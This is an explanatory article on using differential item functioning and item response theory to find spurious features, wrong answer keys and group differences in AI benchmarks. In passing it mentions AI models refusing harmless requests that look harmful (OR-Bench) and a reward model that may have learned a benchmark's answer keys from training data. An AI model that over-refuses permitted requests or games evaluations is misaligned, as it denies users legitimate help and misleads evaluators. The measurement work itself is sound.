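# Using differential item functioning analysis to find spurious features in AI capability evaluations

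## What differential item functioning is and why it is applied to AI benchmarks

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of the same overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Researchers in educational testing developed statistical methods to detect DIF, mainly to find exam questions that might be unfair to women, ethnic minorities or people sitting the exam in a second language. AI researchers now apply the same methods to benchmarks, the sets of questions and tasks used to score and rank AI models. The test-takers are then AI models, and the groups might be models from two developers, or proprietary models and open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

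*Reliability*, Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a mathematics benchmark in which some questions contain formulas in LaTeX. In this markup language, the fraction a/b is written as `\frac{a}{b}`. If proprietary models had more LaTeX in their training data, they would misread fewer formulas and do better on those questions than open models that reason just as well. Someone who looked only at total scores would attribute the whole gap to mathematical reasoning, although part of it comes from reading markup.

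DIF analysis looks for such questions by comparing AI models that do about equally well on the whole benchmark and checking whether one group still does better on particular questions. The LaTeX benchmark is hypothetical, but real benchmarks also show DIF. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports significant DIF relative to English on an average of 48.3% of the tested questions in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages.

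### Constructs, and what else gets into a score

Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, a general ability or disposition that nobody can observe directly and that benchmark designers try to measure through questions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a given textbook. The paper gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One can fairly safely infer that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs much more evidence.

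An *item* is one scored question or task in a benchmark. A *spurious feature* is a property of an item that changes the chance of success but is not part of the construct. If the construct is reasoning, examples include LaTeX notation, the language of the question, and the position of the right answer among the options. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is the testing term for systematic differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of language models that tend to pick option A or the last option, and so score higher when the right answer is in that position.

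Adding more items does not fix this. Random error averages out over a long benchmark, but a preference for option A stays the same from item to item. The benchmark can produce the same ranking every time, and that ranking will still partly reflect the preference.

The chapter writes the problem as an equation for AI model $i$ on item $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the result of AI model $i$ on item $j$. $\theta_i$ is the AI model's position on the construct, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item depends on the construct. $N_i$ is a nuisance ability, which in the example is skill at reading LaTeX, and $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the item depends on that skill. $\gamma_j$ is zero for a problem in plain words and large for one full of nested fractions. $z_{ij}$ is anything specific to this AI model on this item.

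If only one item depended on $N$, the effect would be a little noise in $z$. When many items depend on it, $N$ behaves like a second ability, and the total score mixes $N$ with $\theta$. Evaluators can control for a nuisance that they can observe, or randomize it away, for instance by shuffling the answer options. But according to the chapter, a single benchmark cannot separate a hidden nuisance from $\theta$. DIF analysis adds information about which group each AI model belongs to.

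### From ability to the chance of success

The data are stored in a *response matrix*, a table with one row per test-taker and one column per item, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. Testing 40 AI models on a 500-item benchmark gives 20,000 entries. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of equations for estimating the test-takers' abilities and the items' properties together from this table. Each equation is called a *response model*, which is different from the AI model taking the test.

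The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch response model:

$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

$X_{ij}$ is the entry in the matrix, $\theta_i$ is the ability of AI model $i$, and $b_j$ is the *difficulty* of item $j$. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them and is 50% when they are equal.

The two-parameter response model adds *discrimination*, $a_j$, which is how sharply the item separates high ability from low:

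$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

With $a_j$ close to zero, strong and weak AI models do about equally well on the item, and it reveals almost nothing about them. The three-parameter response model also allows for lucky guesses:

$$P(X_{ij}=1) = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the probability that a test-taker with very low ability gets the item right. With four answer options it should be near 0.25, though rarely exactly that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The following figures show what each parameter does.

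| Response model | Ability one unit below difficulty | Ability equal to difficulty | Ability one unit above difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Two-parameter, $a=2$ | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Three-parameter, $a=2$, $c=0.25$ | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |

An *item characteristic curve* plots the chance of success on an item against ability. The curve is S-shaped, with $b$ setting where it rises, $a$ how steeply it rises, and $c$ the floor from which it starts. In their basic form, all three response models give an item a single curve for all test-takers, but an item with DIF needs two curves, one for each group being compared.

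### The definition of DIF

Item $j$ shows DIF if, at some level of ability $\theta$,

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \theta,\, g=1) \neq P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \theta,\, g=0)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and $g$ marks the group. Testers call the baseline group ($g=0$) the *reference group* and the group they compare with it ($g=1$) the *focal group*. In exams these are usually the majority and a minority. The formula has to condition on $\theta$, because otherwise it would describe any difference in pass rates between the groups.

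It helps to rewrite the Rasch response model in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. DIF is then one more term:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j + \delta_j g_i$$

If $\delta_j$ is zero, the item is equally difficult for both groups. If it is $-1$, the item is one unit harder for the focal group. Stanford AIMS Lab explains this term differently. Any AI model may be unusually good or bad at a particular item, perhaps because it memorized that item in training. Evaluators ordinarily treat such quirks as noise and average them out, but quirks that correlate with group membership are DIF.

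*Uniform DIF* has the same direction and, in log-odds, the same size at every level of ability. Suppose a LaTeX item has difficulty 0 for proprietary models and 1 for open ones. The two characteristic curves have the same shape and never cross, with the open models' curve one unit further to the right. At ability 0, a proprietary model has a 50% chance of passing and an open model has a 27% chance. The gap in percentage points varies with ability, from 23 at ability 0 to 15 at ability 2 and about 7 at ability −2, because almost all models pass an item that is far too easy for them and fail one that is far too hard.

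With *non-uniform DIF*, the difference between groups changes with ability. For example, an item might have difficulty 0 in both groups, but discrimination 1 in the reference group and 2 in the focal group. At an ability one unit below the difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 27% in the reference group and 12% in the focal group. One unit above, the chances are 73% and 88%. Because the curves cross, the differences can cancel when averaged over all ability levels, and an analyst could miss the DIF. The Rasch response model cannot represent non-uniform DIF because it assumes the same discrimination for every item and every group.

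### Impact

Groups can also differ in ability itself. Testers call that difference *impact*, and it is not DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, begin with this distinction and the need to "compare the comparable". Here is an invented item on which the two come apart completely, with 100 AI models in each group:

| Ability level | Proprietary models that solve it | Open models that solve it |
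|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| High | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All | 72 of 100 (72%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The item favours open models by ten points at both levels of ability. Open models do worse overall only because far more of them have low ability, so a reader who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the item favours proprietary models.

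Raw averages from real benchmarks are ambiguous in the same way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that AI models ought to refuse. The 48 closed models had an average pass rate of 0.776, and the 33 open ones 0.507. This 27-point gap could mean that the closed models are more disposed to refuse, that some items work differently in the two groups, or both. The study treats these averages as descriptive and matches the AI models on ability before testing any item.

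Total scores can mislead in either direction, as two examples from biology education show. In *Checking Equity*, Martinková and colleagues (2017) analysed a 20-item test of how well undergraduates understand homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. Men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap. Three methods found no DIF in any item, and the researchers concluded that the gap reflected a difference in understanding of the subject. They then simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical distributions of total scores, both averaging 11.60, on a test with DIF planted in two of its 20 items. All the methods detected both items. Groups can have equal totals despite DIF because a gain elsewhere in the test can offset a loss on one item.

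The first result is the weaker of the two. The researchers knew that their groups of 246 men and 405 women might be too small for the IRT method, for which they cite a recommended 500 per group. Failing to find DIF in a small sample is only limited evidence that there is little of it.

### Why testers stopped saying "biased"

DIF methods grew out of a public argument in the 1960s and 1970s about fairness in American testing. Critics charged that widely used tests contained questions that disadvantaged Black test-takers and other minorities for reasons unrelated to what the tests were meant to measure. Researchers called this problem "item bias" and tried to find the questions responsible. They could not identify them just by comparing groups' pass rates on each question, because a group's lower pass rate might reflect a biased question or unequal schooling.

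A standard way to detect DIF comes from medical research. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the technique in 1959 for studies that look back over patients' histories to find causes of disease. These studies need to compare people who are otherwise similar, as does a fair comparison of test-takers. In 1988, Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization behind many large American exams, described how to use the technique on test questions.

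The neutral name reflects a limit of the method. Zieky (2003) writes in *A DIF Primer*, an ETS guide for non-specialists, that "[n]o statistic can determine whether or not a test question is biased." One reason is that matching is never perfect. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry, test-takers with the same total score will have similar algebra skills but may differ widely in geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF even though they are fair. The same could easily happen with AI models. If one developer trained heavily on geometry problems, the geometry items on a mostly algebraic benchmark might well show DIF in favour of its models. Geometry is part of mathematics, so deleting those items would make the benchmark worse.

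Even with perfect matching, the difference might be one that the test ought to measure. Zieky describes a question about breast cancer that female nurses find easier than equally able male nurses do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge. Martinková and colleagues report a real case from a Czech medical school's admission test, where women did better than men of the same ability on an item about childhood illnesses. The experts who reviewed the item attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children. The faculty still judged it fair, because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

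DIF shows that an item depends on something the matching did not capture. Whether that something belongs to the construct is a separate judgement about content. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an item with DIF as one that rewards a construct-irrelevant feature, which these cases show is too strong. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* treats group differences after matching as evidence that an item responds to something other than the target construct, which is defensible because evidence can be weak.

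Showing that a question is biased takes evidence beyond DIF. Martinková and colleagues cite a study by Noble and others (2012) of six questions that experts had flagged as suspect in a Massachusetts science test for fifth-graders. Five of the six showed DIF against children from poor households and children still learning English. The researchers' interviews with children who had taken the test justify calling the questions unfair, because some of the children understood the science but had still answered incorrectly.

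In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. It is necessary only for bias between the groups being compared. An item whose notation hinders every AI model equally shows no DIF.

### Groups of test-takers and features of items

DIF is an awkward fit for benchmarks because it is a difference between groups of test-takers, while a spurious feature is a property of items. An evaluator who worries that LaTeX is a spurious feature wants to know which items measure the ability to read markup, and has no particular interest in whether proprietary models beat open ones.

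Martinková and colleagues give the usual explanation of DIF, which is that an item draws on a second trait besides the one the test is for, and the groups differ in that second trait. Their example is a question containing the phrase "hypertension is characteristic of diabetic nephropathy", which requires students to understand difficult English as well as homeostasis. Students with weaker English will therefore fail it more often than their knowledge of biology would predict.

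The equation for construct-irrelevant variance makes this precise. Take AI models that all have the same $\theta$, and assume that the item-specific term $z$ averages out to the same value in both groups. The construct term is then equal for everyone, and the difference between the groups' average results on item $j$ is

$$\gamma_j\,(\bar N_1 - \bar N_0)$$

where $\bar N_1$ and $\bar N_0$ are the average nuisance abilities in the focal and reference groups. The first factor belongs to the item and the second to the groups. Suppose that a LaTeX-heavy item has $\gamma_j = 0.5$ and that open models read LaTeX 0.4 units worse than proprietary models of equal ability. Their pass rate on the item will be 20 percentage points lower. On an item in plain words $\gamma_j$ is zero and the gap disappears. It also disappears, on every item, if both groups read LaTeX equally well, however badly the notation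 distorts the scores of individual AI models.

So a spurious feature produces DIF only when the groups differ in how well they handle it. Inferring a spurious feature from DIF is harder, because proprietary and open models may differ in training data, size, tokenization and much else. A gap on an item shows that some product of this form is not zero, but it doesn't identify the $N$ behind it. Anyone who uses DIF on a benchmark therefore has to decide when a difference between groups of AI models is good evidence about a feature of the items.

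## How item response theory came to be used on AI benchmarks

A DIF analyst needs a response matrix, an ability scale for matching AI models, and software for fitting response models. AI researchers have produced all three over the past ten years, mostly to compare AI systems with people, shorten expensive benchmarks and find faulty questions. They seldom asked whether a question works differently for different groups of AI models.

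### Scales built from human answers

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought IRT to natural language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They tested people, who read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The 180 sentence pairs came from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. All five original annotators had agreed on the answer for the 90 easier pairs, and only four had agreed for the 90 harder ones. A thousand crowd workers answered each set. Discarding workers who failed attention checks left 983 answers to each easier pair and 976 to each harder one.

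They then fitted response models and removed items that violated the assumptions. Some items had characteristic curves that did not rise steadily with ability, and others had curves too flat to distinguish between respondents of different ability. This left 124 of the 180 pairs.

The researchers used the surviving items to score a neural network. On the easier pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, the network was 96.5% accurate, but its ability was only −0.13, slightly below the average crowd worker's, because people found these pairs easy too. On the harder contradictions, it was only 78.9% accurate, but its ability was 1.78, higher than that of 96% of the workers.

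Before fitting any models, the researchers had removed six pairs by eye. In one, the first sentence described soccer players going for the ball and the second described "football players" playing a game. The official answer was "contradiction", but people outside the United States might well think that the second sentence follows from the first. DIF analysis could have flagged this pair by comparing American and British workers of equal ability, but the study included only workers in the United States.

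### Classifiers as test-takers

In the same year, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues used classifiers instead of people as the respondents in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories, such as patients with and without heart disease. They trained 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods and treated each case in a dataset as an item. They also added seven artificial classifiers as reference points: three that guess at random, one that always names the most common category, one that always names the rarest, one that is always right and one that is always wrong.

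Researchers applying item response theory to classifiers wanted to know more about a case than how many classifiers fail it. A case that only 10% get right is hard and informative if those are the best classifiers, but it gives almost no information if they are scattered over the whole range of ability. When strong classifiers fail a case more often than weak ones, its discrimination is negative, and its recorded category may be wrong. The researchers added 10% random noise to an artificial dataset of 200 cases to study such problems. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) continued this case-by-case analysis of classifiers.

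Researchers could now train neural networks to serve as test-takers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained an "artificial crowd" of 1,000 networks on SNLI and another 1,000 on classifying phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each network a different random portion of the training data and corrupted some of the labels, so that the networks would range from poor to good at the task.

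They fitted one Rasch model to the networks' answers and another to answers from about 1,000 people, then compared the two difficulty rankings of the items. The rank correlation was 0.41 for SNLI and 0.33 for the film reviews. With a more complex type of network, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.39. When they split the human answers in half and compared the two halves, the correlation was about 0.99 on both tasks.

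The study comes close to a DIF analysis with people and networks as the groups. Under the Rasch response model, items without DIF have the same difficulties in both groups apart from a constant shift, which does not change their order. With about 1,000 test-takers in each group, sampling error can't explain correlations this low. Unless the Rasch response model fitted one of the groups badly, many of the items worked differently for networks and people.

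### Leaderboards and shorter benchmarks

In 2021, *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez et al.) applied IRT to leaderboards. It used an extra parameter that caps the chance of success on an item, and filtered out items that seemed unsolvable. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania et al.), from the same year, found differences between test sets that overall accuracy hides.

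Later work used IRT to save money. In the two-parameter response model, how much an item reveals about an AI model depends on the item's discrimination and on $P$, the AI model's chance of success:

$$\text{information} = a_j^2\,P\,(1-P)$$

An item with discrimination 2 gives information of 1 about an AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, and 0.42 about a model whose ability is one unit higher or lower. With discrimination 1, the maximum is only 0.25. Most items therefore give little information about any particular AI model, so evaluators can leave many of them out. Maia Polo and colleagues' tinyBenchmarks (2024) and Kipnis and colleagues' metabench (2025) cut leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items. The first grouped similar items, and the second selected items by how informative they were.

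Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, chose different items for each AI model. They fitted a two-parameter response model to each of six benchmarks, using the published results of 102 AI models. To test a new AI model, their program picks the most informative item at the current ability estimate, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again. They tested this on successive versions of six AI models saved during training.

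On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the method used one-fiftieth as many items as random sampling, yet its scores fluctuated less from one saved version of a model to the next and better predicted rankings on a related benchmark. The average error in rank fell from 20.0 to 10.1 compared with an earlier method that used ten items per benchmark, but only from 8.7 to 8.6 compared with one that used 143 items.

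*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 192 AI models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. On several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate an AI model's score, which is 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmark.

They also found that the benchmarks do not measure a single safety ability. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the AI models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. AI models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusal, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An analyst who matched AI models on a pooled safety score for DIF analysis would therefore treat one that refuses too much as having the same ability as one that refuses too little.

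Selecting the most informative items can leave spurious features in a benchmark and may even concentrate them. If AI models that reason well also tend to read LaTeX well, an item that requires both skills can separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than an item that requires only reasoning. The item that requires both will then look more informative and be more likely to be selected.

### Finding a wrong answer key

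Researchers also used response patterns to find faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of reporting one total score per AI model. It proves that if the total contains everything a benchmark reveals about ability, and answers to different items are independent given ability, then the Rasch response model must hold. In that response model, the chance of passing each item rises with ability, so AI models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. An item that correlates negatively with the rest violates this prediction and is worth checking for faults.

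The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 AI models on each. For every benchmark, experts reviewed the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items had real defects.

Some items had wrong answer keys or options. In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a 7 as a 3, which removed the correct answer from the options. Other items were ambiguous. A safety benchmark asked in slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", and AI models that misinterpreted "bird", slang for a woman, did better because they wrote about birds. Other items had faulty automatic grading. For an arithmetic question whose answer was 7 dollars, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

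Such grading errors can be common. The researchers checked 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found about 30 invalid. In 93% of the invalid questions, the grading was at fault, so the results depended on how an AI model wrote its answer rather than on its arithmetic.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, designed a more specific test for wrong keys. They used 114 AI models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Some of the benchmarks test knowledge and mathematics. Others present two or more answers to a request and ask which is best. The audit uses a four-parameter response model:

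$$P(X_{ij}=1) = c_j + \frac{d_j-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The new parameter $d_j$ is the chance that an extremely able AI model gives the answer in the key. For a sound item it should be close to 1. If the key is wrong it should be close to 0, because the better an AI model is, the more reliably it gives the true answer and loses the mark. The audit has four steps:

1. Remove items that carry no usable signal. Land and Bikel dropped 137 items on which the most popular answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the AI models that generate text agreed.
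2. Estimate the abilities of the AI models, using only items on which success goes along with success on the rest of the same benchmark section. This keeps most of the wrong keys from distorting the scale.
3. Keep these abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with $d_j=1$ and once with $d_j=0$. The first curve can only rise with ability or stay flat, and the second can only fall or stay flat.
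4. Subtract the average log-likelihood of the first fit from that of the second. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve explains the observed answers. If the difference is positive, the falling curve explains them better, and a reviewer should check the key.

In an invented example, 30 of 50 weak AI models and 5 of 50 strong ones match the answer key on one item. A falling curve can give the weak models a 60% chance of success and the strong ones 10%, for an average log-likelihood of −0.50. A rising curve fits best when it stays flat at 35%, for an average of −0.65. The difference is +0.15, so the audit flags the item. Land and Bikel found a similar value, 0.158, for a real item about business etiquette in Japan, where the answer marked correct is that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

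The audit flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 give a verdict on each answer key after reading other AI models' arguments for and against it. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. When they left out matters of taste, it judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. These verdicts are weaker evidence than expert review, because GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the strong AI models whose disagreement with the key led to the flags. A much simpler check, counting how many of the ten most capable AI models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong AI models disagreeing with the key, and the response model adds a modest improvement.

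Ambiguous items are harder to spot than wrong answer keys. Strong AI models may split between two defensible answers instead of agreeing on one, so the curve may not fall steeply. Land and Bikel found such items mostly towards the bottom of their list of flagged items.

A good item can also produce a falling curve. The audit flagged six of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts. Weak AI models seemed to guess at random on these, while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer key can produce the same response pattern, so someone has to read the question to tell which is the cause. Truong and colleagues note a similar problem with negative correlations, which can also arise when a benchmark measures several skills.

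### Why a wrong key need not produce DIF

Suppose that half of the 100 AI models in the invented example are proprietary and half are open, and that the wrong answer key affects both groups alike. In each group, weak AI models match the key 60% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. The item shows no DIF, because AI models of equal ability match the key equally often in both groups. Both groups share a single item curve, but it slopes the wrong way, falling as ability rises.

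The LaTeX item from the previous section, by contrast, has a correct key, and success on it rises with ability in both groups, but it is harder for open models. If an auditor pools all the AI models, the combined curve still rises, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. Passing an audit for wrong keys is therefore no evidence that an item is free of DIF.

A defective item can still show DIF if the groups respond differently to the defect. The grader that rejected "$7.00" would produce DIF between two developers' AI models if only one developer trained its models to write prices with two decimals. The slang question could produce DIF if one group had been trained on more British or Australian English. A wrong key would cause it if AI models in one group had learned that key in training. Land and Bikel found a possible case of this in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (an AI model trained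 to score answers). It agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar AI models. They could not determine whether it had been trained on the benchmark data or tuned too closely to that kind of benchmark.

Land and Bikel also made one of the few comparisons between groups in this literature. They held the item parameters fixed and estimated each AI model's ability separately for every section of the benchmarks. The six reward models tended to do better than their own average when choosing the preferred answer and worse on factual and mathematical questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability. This resembles DIF, but for whole sections rather than single items. A DIF analyst would also look for items within a section that favour reward models over other models of equal ability.

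Most of these studies instead give each item one curve for all AI models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, state this as an assumption of "measurement invariance", which here means that items have the same parameters in every group. They rely on it to put AI models from two leaderboards on one scale, although one leaderboard records only right and wrong answers and the other records the probability that an AI model gave to the right answer. DIF analysis tests whether measurement invariance holds.

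### How estimates depend on the pool of AI models

An IRT scale has no natural zero, because adding one to everyone's ability and every item's difficulty leaves the predicted chances of success the same. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the average ability in their pool to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If ten very strong AI models join the pool, the estimated abilities of the others fall, even though they haven't changed. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a set of tutorial slides, describes this dependence on the pool as critical in AI, where the choice of population is often arbitrary.

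A shift in the whole scale is harmless, because analysts can correct for it with items that both pools have answered. Changes in the items' order of difficulty are more serious. Different items were difficult for Lalor and colleagues' artificial crowds than for people, so an analyst could not have used the human difficulties for the networks. Items with DIF cause the same problem to a lesser extent. If 80 of 100 AI models in a pool are proprietary, a single curve for such an item will mostly describe the proprietary models and fit the open ones badly.

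The pool also affects how well an audit works. In tests on GSM8K, Truong and colleagues found more real defects among their 50 flagged items as they added AI models and as they drew them from more organizations. They recommend 60 to 80 AI models from at least ten organizations. Land and Bikel thinned out their pool while keeping its range of ability, and counted how many of the 100 most suspicious items were really mislabelled:

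| AI models in the pool | Mislabelled items among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

These figures may be too optimistic for a DIF analysis, which has to divide the pool into groups. A pool of 57 AI models is nearly as good as one of 114 for finding wrong answer keys, but splitting it into two equal groups leaves fewer than 30 in each. Related AI models also tend to give similar answers, so the effective sample size is even smaller.

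### Few test-takers and many items

Human testing usually involves hundreds or thousands of people and at most about 100 questions. AI evaluation instead involves many questions and few models. Land and Bikel's full response model has about 80,000 parameters, which they estimated from the answers of 114 AI models.

Each AI model answers thousands of items, so the estimate of its ability is fairly certain. Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination are much less certain because the item has only one answer from each AI model. Asking the same AI model again does not solve this because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries can reduce the noise in its answers but do not add independent test-takers.

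Under the Rasch response model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test-takers, and it is this low only if every test-taker's ability equals the item's difficulty. In that case, the difference in difficulty between two groups, which DIF analysis estimates, has a standard error of about 0.13 with 500 people in each group and 0.4 with 50 AI models in each group. With 50 models per group, DIF analysis would probably detect the LaTeX item that was one unit harder for open models, but it could easily miss an item that was half a unit harder.

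A small pool of AI models can also leave some item parameters without finite estimates. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every model passes, the estimated difficulty heads towards minus infinity.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevent this with priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. To test the effect, they split their AI models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked how discriminating the 25 most discriminating items from the first half were in the second. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on the safety benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. A DIF analyst who compares discriminations between two groups without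 such a safeguard could easily mistake this instability for non-uniform DIF.

Standard software was not built for matrices of this shape. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) tested several programs on results for 2,211 AI models from a public leaderboard. The widely used R package mirt failed to produce estimates for four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 items in this dataset. In simulations, the Python package py-irt was much less accurate than the other programs. The paper's own method handled all six and was 41 to 86 times faster than the best alternative.

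That method does not allow negative discrimination. This is reasonable for ranking AI models, but it makes an item with a wrong answer key look uninformative when its curve actually falls as ability rises. An analyst who uses such software should check for wrong keys separately before testing for DIF.

### The call for item-level data

All of this work requires results for each item. Every evaluation produces a response matrix, but developers and leaderboards often publish only the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should release these item-level results by default, along with each item's content, the test conditions and the AI models' responses. Average scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro have risen, for instance, but the averages alone don't show whether AI models became more capable or had seen the questions in training.

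The position paper also introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 items. It acknowledges objections about leaked questions, storage and extra work for researchers, but argues that these are manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores.

OpenEval stores the original question separately from the prompt that the AI model received, and records each model's settings. This is useful for DIF analysis because an analyst can search the item texts for features such as LaTeX, and can use the models' names to sort them by developer or by whether their parameters are public. But the number of AI models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Eleven is far too few to split into groups, and even 252 may not be enough if most belong to one group.

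Combining results from several sources gives a larger sample but can itself create differences. When Takayama and Shimizu merged MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the evaluation procedures. If most of the open models came from one leaderboard and most of the proprietary models from the other, a difference in prompts or grading could be mistaken for a difference between open and proprietary models.

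## Turning a suspected surface feature into a comparison between groups

Once evaluators have a response matrix, they have to decide what to compare. Suppose they suspect that AI models do better on a multiple-choice benchmark when the correct answer is option A. DIF methods compare groups, so the evaluators need to turn this suspicion about items into a comparison between groups. They could compare one developer's AI models with another's, the same AI models on two versions of each question, or AI models with people. They could also label every item by the position of its correct answer and check whether the label predicts which items favour which group.

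### What has to differ between the groups

Let $N_i$ be the amount by which placing the correct answer at A raises the log-odds of success for AI model $i$. The Rasch response model then becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j + x_j N_i$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the correct answer to item $j$ is A and 0 otherwise. (This is a simplification, since an AI model drawn to option A must also lose some marks when the answer is elsewhere.)

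In an invented example, $N$ is 0.8 for every AI model from developer X and 0.2 for every model from developer Y. On an item whose answer is A and whose difficulty equals the models' ability, X's models answer correctly 69% of the time and Y's models 55%. This difference of 0.6 in log-odds is DIF.

If $N$ were 0.8 for both developers, the DIF would be zero, just as LaTeX causes none when both groups read it equally well. The DIF would also be zero if neither developer's models gained from option A on average, even if half of X's models were biased toward it and the other half were equally biased against it. A feature causes DIF only if the groups differ, on average and at equal ability, in their sensitivity to it.

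So the evaluator needs a reason from outside the benchmark to expect such a difference, and earlier experiments can provide one. *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models* reports five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, all now old models, judged how similar things were. The order and labels of the options biased all three models, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 but was not always better.

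Measuring sensitivity directly is better still. The evaluator can shuffle the options on a separate set of questions, estimate $N$ for each AI model, and form one group with high values and one with low values. The questions have to be separate because sorting AI models by their success on the benchmark's own A items would automatically produce DIF on those items.

The comparisons measure different quantities. The table below assumes equal numbers of AI models from X and Y, and assumes that people gain 0.3 when the answer is A.

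| Comparison | Question it answers | Result (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| X's AI models with Y's | Which items favour one developer's models at equal ability? | 0.6 on each item with answer A |
| Each item with its answer at A, then at C | How much does position change success? | 0.5 on average |
| AI models with people | Which items are relatively easier for AI models than for people? | 0.2 on each item with answer A |
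| Items coded by position, X's models with Y's | Does position account for the differences between developers? | 0.6 across all items with answer A |

### Comparing groups of AI models

Evaluators can group AI models by developer, access, architecture or training method. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests comparing models fine-tuned for summarization with general-purpose ones, to find items where specialist vocabulary gives the fine-tuned models an advantage irrelevant to the ability being tested. These groups are well chosen because fine-tuning is a reason to expect them to differ in how sensitive they are to the vocabulary.

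Developer is the easiest grouping, since an AI model's name usually reveals it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* required at least eight AI models per developer, which left only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. When models were matched on a single refusal score, 13 of the 398 HarmBench items showed significant DIF between the two developers, but most of these flags disappeared under finer matching. Comparing closed and open models on the same response matrix flagged no items, possibly because the closed group contains Anthropic's models and most of OpenAI's, so differences between the two developers can average out within it.

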